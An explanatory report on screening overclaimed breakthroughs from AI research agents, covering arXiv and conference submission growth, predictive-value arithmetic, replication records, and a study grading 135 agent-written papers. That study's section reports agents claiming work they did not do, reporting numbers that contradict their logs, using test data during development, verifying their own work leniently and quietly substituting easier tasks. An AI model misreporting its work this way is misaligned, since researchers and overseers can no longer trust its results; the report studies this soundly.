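# Screening overclaimed breakthroughs from AI research systems

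## What it means to screen a breakthrough claim

Screening a research claim means quickly judging whether it is likely to be true, so that experts can spend their time on the claims that pass. Journal editors and conference referees have long done this for human work. The job has changed because AI systems now run experiments, write papers and announce proofs faster than specialists can check them. Some of these announcements are true, and a few are important. Others are overclaims, meaning statements stronger than their evidence supports, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

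A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. It usually consists of a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe one such loop for mathematics, in which the model proposes a solution, writes code to test it numerically, reads any error messages, and drops approaches that fail. They also cite a different system, Aristotle, which solved one of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped generate the proof strategy, and the mathematician Terence Tao and others verified the result.

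An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and criticises or scores it. The first full-scale trial at a major conference took place at the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system reviewed 22,977 papers there in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined every paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), ran code to test the mathematics, drafted a review and criticised its own draft. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

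A proof checker is software, such as Lean, that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person or an AI system first has to translate the argument from ordinary mathematical prose into that language. The checker's result applies only to the formal statement, so a reader still has to confirm that this statement matches the announced theorem.

### How many claims there are

The best running count of submissions comes from arXiv, the repository where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers, often before any journal has refereed them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support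 tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Volunteer moderators check whether a submission meets basic scholarly standards but do not referee it, so a paper can appear on arXiv without anyone having tested its claims.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit every submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with at most three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. The reasoning is that before AI, the labour of writing limited each author's output, so moderators had to restrain only the rare person who submitted far more than usual. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope", along with single studies split into several articles and dense AI-written papers.

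Submissions rose anyway, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is limited evidence, but we would expect this rise if much of the growth comes from people who post one or two papers a month, whom the cap does not affect.

Conferences do referee, and they face the same growth. AAAI counted nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference, though Biswas and colleagues put the initial figure at more than 30,000. Staff removed those that broke the submission rules, leaving roughly 23,000, nearly twice the number reviewed the year before. To handle them, AAAI expanded its programme committee to over 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size. Growing that much in a year means taking in many people with little experience of refereeing, so the conference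 gained less expert judgment than the number of reviewers suggests.

Some human reviewers now use language models too, even when told not to. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports on an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) involving over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organisers banned some reviewers from any use of language models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under that ban said they had used one. This matters for screening because a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and a human reviewer who relies on a chatbot will tend to repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

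None of these totals separates papers that research agents wrote from papers whose human authors used AI to tidy the prose. Some authors may understand little of what they submit. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reports that one of its editors-in-chief questioned the people behind ten submissions about their papers, and most could not answer elementary or technical questions. The ten papers were already heading for rejection without review, so they are weak evidence about the average paper, but they show that a named human author does not guarantee that anyone understands the result.

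### Five ways to be wrong

Suppose a research agent announces a catalyst that doubles the yield of an industrial chemical reaction, and the announcement is wrong. It could be wrong in any of five ways, which require different checks.

An overclaimed breakthrough could be an honest error. For example, the agent's analysis script might count leftover solvent as product without anyone noticing. Such errors are common even in careful work. Google offers authors an AI reviewer, the Paper Assistant Tool, to check their drafts before submission. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that, at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Only some authors chose to respond, so the true share may well be lower.

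A breakthrough claim can also fail because of an honest error. Woodruff and colleagues describe a preprint that claimed a major advance in cryptography, a way to build very short, easily checked proofs that a computation is correct, based on a standard hardness assumption. An AI reviewer found that the paper's definition required perfect consistency, while its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which allows a small chance of failure. Human readers had at first missed this mismatch, which invalidated the claim.

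Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced. For example, if the catalyst run at 80 degrees crashes, the agent might fill the empty cell in its table with a plausible number. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) collected manuscripts containing notes that are close to admissions of fabrication. One submission to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations has the note "All values are simulated placeholder results" in its tables, with an instruction to replace them with real outputs. Shah searched for such phrases automatically, then read the matches and discarded the ambiguous ones. He cautions that the notes do not establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

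In misattribution, the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. The doubled yield occurred at high pressure, but the paper reports it as a result at normal pressure. This is harder to spot than fabrication because anyone who searches the laboratory records for the figure will find it. The screener has to check which run produced it.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every sentence in the paper is accurate. For example, an agent might test 200 catalysts and report only the one that did best in a single trial. Readers would have no reason to suspect luck unless they knew about the other 199.

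Finally, a correct result can come with an inflated description. A catalyst might double the yield as claimed, but chemists may have published the same compound decades ago, or no factory may still use the reaction. Repeating the experiment won't reveal the exaggeration, because the result is correct. Catching it takes someone who knows the field or a good literature search.

These categories describe the gap between claim and evidence and leave out motive, because a language model can fill a blank table cell without intending anything, and the table is still wrong. A careful reader may catch an error in reasoning or an inflated description from the paper alone. Fabrication, misattribution and selective reporting are harder to catch this way, because the paper can read well even when it doesn't match the records of the work.

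### What a passed check is worth

Once a claim has passed a check, such as an AI review, a referee's review or a rerun of the code, our confidence that it is true should depend on three quantities.

The base rate, b, is the share of unscreened claims of that kind that are true. The sensitivity, s, is the share of true claims that pass the check. The false positive rate, f, is the share of false claims that pass it. A claim counts as true only if it is true as stated. For example, the claim "this is a new and important catalyst" is false if the catalyst was already known, even if the chemistry is good.

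Out of N claims, b·N are true and the check passes s·b·N of them. The remaining (1−b)·N are false, and f·(1−b)·N of those pass as well. The share of passed claims that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is the first group divided by both groups together. N cancels:

positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + f·(1−b))

If 10 of 1,000 claimed breakthroughs are true, b is 0.01. A check that passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones will pass 9 of the 10 true claims and about 50 of the 990 false ones. Of the 59 or so claims that pass, 9 are true, or about 15%.

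People tend to find this surprising, because the check is a good one. It gives the right verdict on about 95% of the claims put to it. But false claims outnumber true ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a lot of claims. The same check applied to other mixtures of claims gives very different results:

| Base rate | True claims passed, per 1,000 | False claims passed, per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
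|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

The same check can therefore be more reliable on one set of papers than on another, which is why the submission figures matter. Suppose AI doubles the number of claimed breakthroughs to 2,000 while the number of true ones stays at 10. With the same check, the positive predictive value falls from 15% to about 8%, and experts have about 108 surviving claims to read instead of 59. If research agents produce proportionally more true breakthroughs too, the base rate stays the same and only the workload grows. Which of these is happening probably varies by field. Measured failure rates of human research offer a starting estimate of b, though it may not be a good one for machines.

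The formula also shows that when true claims are rare, nearly all the gain in confidence comes from rejecting more false claims. In the example, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the positive predictive value only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% increases it from 15% to 48%.

At the other extreme, a check that passes everything has s and f both equal to 1, so the formula returns b and a pass provides no evidence for the claim. Some AI reviewers have come close to this. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics meeting, using instructions taken from the field's reviewer guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted close to two-thirds. The conference had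 accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

That result needs careful interpretation because conference acceptance does not establish that a paper is correct, the models are no longer current, and a bare request for a review gets less out of a model than a staged system like AAAI's, which also used GPT-5. An overall pass rate also leaves s and f unknown unless it is close to 0% or 100%. To measure f, someone has to collect claims known to be false and count how many pass. Biswas and colleagues did a version of this for their system by planting errors in published papers.

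### The cost of turning away a true claim

In the example, the check rejected one of the ten true breakthroughs. Almost all of the more than 940 rejected claims were rightly rejected, so nobody has much reason to recheck them. Wrongly rejected claims are easy to undercount because they may leave no trace, whereas a false claim that passes tends to be discovered eventually, when others try to build on it and fail.

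Screening also has to avoid rejecting true claims, so a high positive predictive value is not enough. Imagine a stricter version of the check that passes 60% of true claims and 1% of false ones. About 6 true and 10 false claims now get through, so the positive predictive value rises to about 38%, and experts have only 16 papers to read. But the strict check rejects four real breakthroughs, while the lenient one rejected only one. With the lenient check, experts read about 40 more false claims to recover three more true ones. That extra reading is not worthwhile if the claims are minor improvements to a benchmark score, but it clearly is if one of them is a treatment for a common cancer. Screening in several stages, with a lenient check first and a strict one afterwards, makes this tradeoff easier but does not remove it.

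Both sides of the dispute over arXiv's monthly submission cap are concerned about delays to sound work. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who objects to the policy, points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and that the volunteers' available hours now determine how much science enters the record. The cap applies regardless of content, so a prolific author's third paper of the month has to wait whether it is right or wrong. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that good papers by other people could wait days or weeks as a result. The cap moves the delay from everyone in the queue to the people who submit most, which is fair if most of their papers are poor but a loss if some of them have simply become faster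 at doing good research.

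## How often announced discoveries have failed

The formula for positive predictive value requires a base rate, and only human research has a long enough record to supply one. Journals retract roughly one paper in a thousand, but in several fields about half of published findings fail when other researchers repeat the study. These figures differ because they count different things, and neither is quite the base rate a screener needs.

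### Retractions

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) counts retractions among 107 million papers from 1992 to 2021. By October 2025, journals had retracted about 0.12% of the papers from 2021, or one in 830. The retraction rate doubled about every 5.6 years over those three decades. Other counts differ because researchers build their datasets differently. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites estimates from 0.02% to 0.08% of papers, and a rate above 0.2% for 2022.

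Part of the rise in retractions reflects better detection. The median delay between publication and retraction fell from about 21 years for papers from 1992 to about 2 years for recent ones. Some of that fall occurs because a paper from 2019 cannot yet have been retracted after 20 years. For the same reason, the figure for 2021 will keep rising. Bulk retractions also affect the totals. Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks retractions, told a US congressional hearing in April 2026 that the spike around 2023 came from 11,000 papers that Wiley retracted after buying the publisher Hindawi.

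Retractions miss most errors because journals use them mainly against misconduct. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, says in WPR's *More published research should be debunked and retracted, watchdogs say* that two-thirds of retractions involve misconduct and about 20% involve honest error. At the 2021 retraction rate, journals would retract about one paper in 4,000 for honest error. Bad statistics almost never lead to a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Retractions aren't enough* (2016) discusses a group of studies that its author considers to have fatal statistical flaws. Nobody had suggested that the data were fake, no journal had retracted or corrected the papers, and the author expected that none ever would.

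Journals often leave a paper in place even when evidence of faking is public. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, found that journals had retracted 34.1% of 2,213 papers that readers had flagged for duplicated images. Journals had also retracted 28.7% of 29,956 suspected products of paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers and authorship. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had criticised on the website PubPeer, of which only 21.5% ever received a correction.

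A low retraction rate can also mean that nobody is looking for problems. Oransky thinks anaesthesiology and cancer biology have many retractions because researchers there search for problems, and that readers should trust those fields more as a result. Closer scrutiny may also help explain the retraction rate in computer science, which Venturini and colleagues found to be about 4.5 times the global rate. They add that databases index conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate the figure.

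### Replication projects

A replication repeats a study with new data or a new implementation. Large replication projects come closer to measuring how many findings are wrong because they choose studies from a defined pool rather than relying on complaints to identify them.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. The replication teams used the original materials when they could get them and registered their plans publicly before collecting data. Of the original studies, 97 had claimed a statistically significant effect, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if no effect existed. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 (36%) were. The average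 effect, expressed as a correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

Some of those failures were predictable from the original papers. Of the strongest original results, where chance would produce such data less than 0.1% of the time, 63% replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 that barely reached the 5% threshold. Effects that readers rated as surprising replicated less often, and breakthroughs are nearly always surprising. The original team's experience and expertise made little difference, so a screener can learn more from the strength of the reported evidence than from who wrote the paper.

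Publication in a famous journal offers only limited protection against false or exaggerated findings. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 experiments from those two journals with samples about five times as large. Thirteen replicated (62%), and the average effect was about half the original size. Effects estimated to be real were still only 71% as large as first reported, so true findings are exaggerated too. Other researchers predicted well which studies would replicate, which suggests that experts can often spot a weak claim before anyone repeats the work. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* reported a similar rate, with 11 of 18 studies replicating.

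The evidence from biology is thinner because the experiments are harder to repeat. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, set out to redo 193 experiments from 53 influential papers on cells and animals. They completed 50, from 23 papers. Missing information was one obstacle, as the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). The 50 experiments covered 158 effects, of which 112 had numerical results that the team could score on five yes-or-no criteria. Of these 112, 46% succeeded on a majority of the criteria. The success rate was 40% for claims that a treatment had an effect and 80% for claims that it had none.

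The newest results come from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49.3% replicated. Another 9.7% produced a significant effect in a different direction or pattern. Rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but each discipline had so few papers that differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

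| Project | Studies repeated | Share that replicated | Size of effects in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Open Science Collaboration) | 100 | 36% | About half the original, on average |
| Laboratory economics (*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*) | 18 | 61% | 66% of the original, on average |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | About half the original, on average |
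| Preclinical cancer biology (Errington and colleagues) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 46% of effects | Median 85% smaller, for positive effects |
| Social and behavioural sciences (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*) | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation 0.10, against 0.25 originally |

A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The replication may have differed in some way that mattered, or the effect may be real but too small for the new study to detect. The SCORE teams had ample statistical power to find effects as large as the originals, but less to find effects a third of that size. They also chose only positive results to repeat. These include a disproportionate number of results inflated by chance, so effects would shrink somewhat on replication even if all the original research had been done properly. The success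 rate also depends on how success is defined. Across the thirteen definitions the SCORE researchers applied, the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

The size of a claimed effect often matters as much as its direction. A drug that shrinks tumours by 5% is a different discovery from one that shrinks them by 35%. In the cancer project's replications, 79% of positive effects were in the same direction as the original, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But only 3 of 97 numerical effects were at least as large as originally reported, when about half would be expected if the original measurements were unbiased. When a large effect is announced, the true effect is therefore probably smaller than reported, even if it is real.

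### Errors in published AI papers

Replication projects of this kind have mostly covered people, cells and animals. The largest count of errors in AI research itself comes from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which used a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from ICLR, TMLR and NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference. One copy of the model searched for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps and numbers that differed between text and table. A second copy re-examined each reported mistake and discarded false alarms. Both were told to ignore matters of judgment such as novelty and experimental design.

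The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. At NeurIPS the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Part of that rise could come from a 2024 rule that required appendices in the main file, which gave the checker more pages to search. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase. The average also rose, by less, at ICLR (from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025) and at TMLR, but the study does not establish what caused the increases at the three venues.

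The checker also makes mistakes. Members of the team examined 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure how many errors it missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60%. Taken at face value, these two figures imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60), more than the 4.66 the checker reported. That estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the sample of 316 came only from papers with at least one serious-looking flag. More recent models miss fewer errors. The best one in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found 71 of 100 planted errors, though in a different set of papers.

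Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a mistyped symbol or a reference to the wrong equation. The checker marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in 23.8% of the papers from ICLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 36.0% of those from TMLR. That label covers invalid proofs and anything else that might seriously confuse a typical reader. One paper, for instance, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it held about 0.3 million. The share of papers whose main result is wrong could therefore be much lower. The percentages also don't measure how many experiments are impossible to reproduce, because the checker read only the papers and never ran any code.

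### Five announcements that failed or shrank

Surveys of ordinary papers may be a poor guide to spectacular announcements, which attract far more scrutiny. Five well-known cases show how that scrutiny works and how long it takes.

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than the electricity could account for. Physicists immediately objected that ordinary fusion on that scale would release enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room. Groups at Caltech, MIT and elsewhere tried the experiment and found neither the excess heat nor the radiation. Physicists at MIT also showed that a gamma-ray peak in the original data had the wrong shape to come from fusion. By the American Physical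 Society's meeting at the start of May, less than six weeks after the announcement, most physicists had rejected the claim. A US Department of Energy panel agreed in November.

Other laboratories could not reproduce cold fusion, but the team that announced faster-than-light neutrinos reproduced its own result, which made the claim harder to dismiss. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a detector in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had checked its analysis for months, and chance was an implausible explanation for the result. In November it repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of particles and got the same answer. In February 2012 it reported a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system. The November test had used the same cable and so had repeated the error. A neighbouring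 experiment measured a normal speed in March, and OPERA's corrected result in June agreed.

In July 2023, a South Korean group posted two preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. That would mean it carried current without resistance or cooling. The recipe was simple, and laboratories around the world began making samples within days. Some researchers noticed that the reported drop in resistance occurred near 104 °C, where copper sulfide, an impurity in the samples, changes its structure and conducts better. Less than four weeks after the preprints appeared, a group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart had grown crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators.

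In November 2023 a team at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that did much of the research itself, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the identifications. In January 2024 he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues released a full reanalysis, which concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements occupy the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed that each element would have its own position. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of autonomous synthesis. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous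 Research Agents* that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying what it has made.

In the fifth case, outsiders had no experiment to repeat. In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student posted a paper reporting that, among more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed company, those with access to an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. Two eminent MIT economists praised it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked them how the tool and the laboratory worked. They could not settle the questions and took them to the university. In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the origin or validity of the data and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

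These cases do not yield a failure rate, because people remember them for having failed. A fair estimate would also have to count the announcements that sounded just as unlikely and held up, and nobody has a matching list of those. For example, in 1986 two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich reported signs of superconductivity in a ceramic at around 35 degrees above absolute zero, well above the previous record. Other groups confirmed it within months, and the pair won the Nobel Prize the next year.

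Famous claims are also a poor guide to how quickly errors come to light. All five claims failed within nine months, partly because they were important enough to attract immediate attention. Cold fusion and LK-99 could also be tested with modest equipment. Years may pass before anyone tests an unremarkable paper, or one that requires a rare instrument. The median delay of 21 years for retracted papers from 1992 is probably closer to how long it takes when few people are checking.

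### Applying the record to AI-produced claims

The best argument for applying these rates to research agents is that the causes of failure do not depend on who does the research. The SCORE researchers list common causes, including small samples, unreported negative results and publication decisions based on a significance threshold. An agent that tests many ideas on a small dataset and reports the best will exaggerate for the same statistical reason a human would.

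The base rate in the formula is the share of claims that are true before any check. Every study in the replication projects had already passed a journal's referees, so a replication rate is not a base rate in this sense. If half of published findings are true and referees accept true findings twice as often as false ones, the odds that a finding is true are 1 to 1 among published findings but 1 to 2 among submissions, a base rate of 33%. If referees accept true findings four times as often, the base rate is 20%. A claim that a research agent posts directly on arXiv is unrefereed, like a submission, so about half is too optimistic a starting point even if agents are as reliable as people.

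Agents also differ from people in ways that could raise or lower the rate. An agent that can run hundreds of studies has less reason to choose its ideas carefully than a laboratory that needs a year for each one, and if it pursues poorer ideas, a smaller share of its claims will be true. On the other hand, most agents work with code and fixed datasets, which are easier to test again than animals or people, provided the records are available. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

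Computational research by humans has not been very reproducible either. When the SCORE team had to write its own code to reanalyse existing data, it obtained exactly the same results less than half the time, The New York Times (2026) reports. An audit that used AI agents to rerun papers from ICML 2026 also had little success with most of them, Cheng Qian (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

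Nobody has yet measured a comparable rate for agents. A good estimate would require a random sample of agent-written claims and independent teams to test them. The estimate would soon be out of date because the systems change every few months, whereas psychologists in 2015 worked much as they had in 2008. Mathematics should be treated separately because proof checkers can remove most of the uncertainty that replication projects measure.

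Until such figures exist, the starting estimate depends heavily on the reference class, the group of past claims with which a screener compares the new one. Suppose an agent runs an online experiment and reports a surprising effect on people's moral judgments, and chance alone would produce data at least that strong 3% of the time. The estimated probability that the finding will replicate is about 49% if the screener bases it on social and behavioural science as a whole, and 36% if they base it on the 2015 psychology project. It is 25% if they use only that project's social psychology studies, and 26% if they use only its original results of similar statistical strength.

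The narrower classes resemble the claim more closely but contain fewer cases. The last figure rests on 6 successes out of 23, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 46%. The screener also cannot simply combine the low figures, because many of the same studies appear in more than one class. A starting estimate of about 25% seems reasonable for an experiment published in a journal by a human team, and a lower one for an agent's unrefereed preprint.

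The narrowest reference class can be useless for judging a breakthrough. When LK-99 appeared, no earlier claim of superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure had held up, so that class gives a base rate of zero. But every problem has a record of complete failure until someone solves it, and a screener who used that record alone would reject the first correct solution. In 1986 the same reasoning would have ruled out the IBM ceramic. A wider class, such as striking claims about new materials from competent laboratories, contains some successes, but nobody has counted the failures, so the estimate has to be a broad range. Even a range of 1% to 10% is too broad to show whether a claim that passes the earlier example check is probably false or probably true.

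## How papers written by research agents misstate the work

A paper by a research agent may describe a different experiment from the one the agent ran, and sometimes the agent ran no experiment at all. This problem arises before anyone tries to replicate the finding. In a large test from October 2026, 114 of 135 such papers failed a check of whether their claims matched their code and records.

### Fifteen open problems, nine agents

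For that test, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers for *Into the Unknown*. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these studies, and each would deserve publication if done well. The 15 problems cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials and scientific machine learning, and an agent could work on all of them using only code. Some involve developing a better method, while others are more exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

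Nine agents then wrote a paper on every problem. They started with the original paper, its code and data, and a task description that set out the direction, the required files and the conditions the paper had to meet. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and supplied computing power on the scientists' advice. Whenever an agent stopped, they restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds. A paper took about 14 hours on average.

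Graders judged each of the 135 papers on three conditions. A paper met the integrity condition if it contained no fabrication and a grader could trace its claims to the code and logs. It met the completeness condition if the agent had handed in everything the task required, and the sufficiency condition if the work reached the standard the scientist had set. Each condition consisted of many narrow questions, and a paper had to pass all of them to meet it. Of the papers, 21 met the integrity condition, one met the completeness condition, and none met the sufficiency condition.

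Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers that failed as not honest. That seems too strong, because the grading doesn't measure intent, and a paper can fail for one outdated parameter in its text as well as for an invented experiment. But most of these papers would fail even without the all-or-nothing rule. If passing 90% of the integrity questions were enough, the number of passes would rise only from 21 to 31, and six of the nine agents would still have none.

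### What was wrong with the papers

The most common fault, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code or protocol. For instance, in a paper on choosing measurements for automated experiments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had kept a calibration weight at 1 throughout, but a run it had launched used 0.5. In 85 papers the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers had several of these faults.

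Other problems were less frequent. In 23 papers the agent had used held-out test data while developing its method, which makes the method look better than it is. Another 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported the results of the existing method used as the baseline. Only two papers contained the crudest kind of fabrication, a result typed into the code and presented as computed. Similarly, researchers who traced individual numbers to their sources found that most unsupported numbers are misattributed.

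The agents differed greatly:

| Agent | Papers that met the integrity condition, of 15 | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict the record | Work claimed but not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
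| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Knowing which model wrote a paper therefore helps a screener, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 met the integrity condition on no papers, while its successor, Opus 5.5, met it on four. General ability is only a rough guide to whether an agent will meet the condition. The three agents that did best on the scientists' own requirements were the only ones that ever met it. But Fable 5, which came fourth, never did, even though it passed 71% of the questions about those requirements, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

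Incomplete records were even more common. In 128 of the 135 papers, required files, such as a log for each training run or a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, were missing or inadequate. Some of these omissions are clerical, but they limit what anyone can check. Without a dated plan, a reader cannot tell whether the agent chose its analysis before or after seeing the results.

### A checklist that could not find the missing runs

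In one example that Lee and colleagues reconstruct, an agent, Claude Fable 5, checked its work and still claimed too much. It planned to test four families of kernels, each at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. A kernel is a mathematical function, here a component of the method under study.

The agent then wrote a script to launch its experiments, but included the four families only at setting 7. It wrote a second script to check that the experiments were complete, which took its list of expected runs from the launch script rather than from the plan. The check therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete and no missing outputs, although the four runs at setting 6 had never started. The agent kept relying on the result in later rounds of review.

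A human researcher could easily make the same mistake. It is hard to spot from the paper because "all 41 runs finished" is accurate, and a reader who repeats the check will get the same answer. To find the gap, someone has to compare the list of runs with the original plan, which is one reason a missing plan matters.

Lee and colleagues read the working records behind a random sample of 64 papers to see how common such behaviour was. In 58 they found lenient self-verification, meaning that the agent accepted a limited check as proof of something broader. In 34 the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21 it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission. The sample was drawn from only 105 of the 135 submissions, so the shares for the full set could be somewhat different.

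While studying noise in a quantum algorithm, Claude Opus 5 found a bug in how it averaged angles. It corrected the calculation in one part of its code and said the affected figure was fixed, but the plotting code still used the old statistic. Its final audit checked mostly for formatting errors and leftover placeholders, and everything passed.

Agents did catch some of their own serious errors. Fable 5 first reported that its model of atomic forces ran 1.6 times as fast as the standard one. It then noticed that it had given its own model eight processor threads and the standard model only one. When it timed both on a single thread, the advantage shrank to about 8%.

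### How far to trust the grades

GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the best results, was also the judge. It graded every paper four times, and a paper passed a question if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. Lee and colleagues chose Astra because its verdicts were more repeatable. It gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of a set of 52 papers, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra could still have made the same mistake in all four gradings of a paper.

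They also compared Astra's grades with those of the scientists, who read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent wrote each one. Astra's grades agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with about 80% of the other major weaknesses that the grading questions covered. This is decent evidence that Astra can identify real faults, but weaker evidence about the integrity results, because the scientists judged goals and scientific quality and did not trace numbers to logs. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could not show whether Astra reported faults that did not exist. Nor could it show whether Astra favours its own work, because Astra wrote none of the papers.

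An older benchmark, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), offers a reason to take that possibility seriously. Two models scored experiments by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave significantly higher scores than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison cannot separate self-preference from generosity, so Claude may simply be a more generous marker. Checking whether a number appears in a log also depends less on the grader's judgment than giving an overall score does. We would still want another developer's model to grade Astra's papers before relying on the 11 out of 15.

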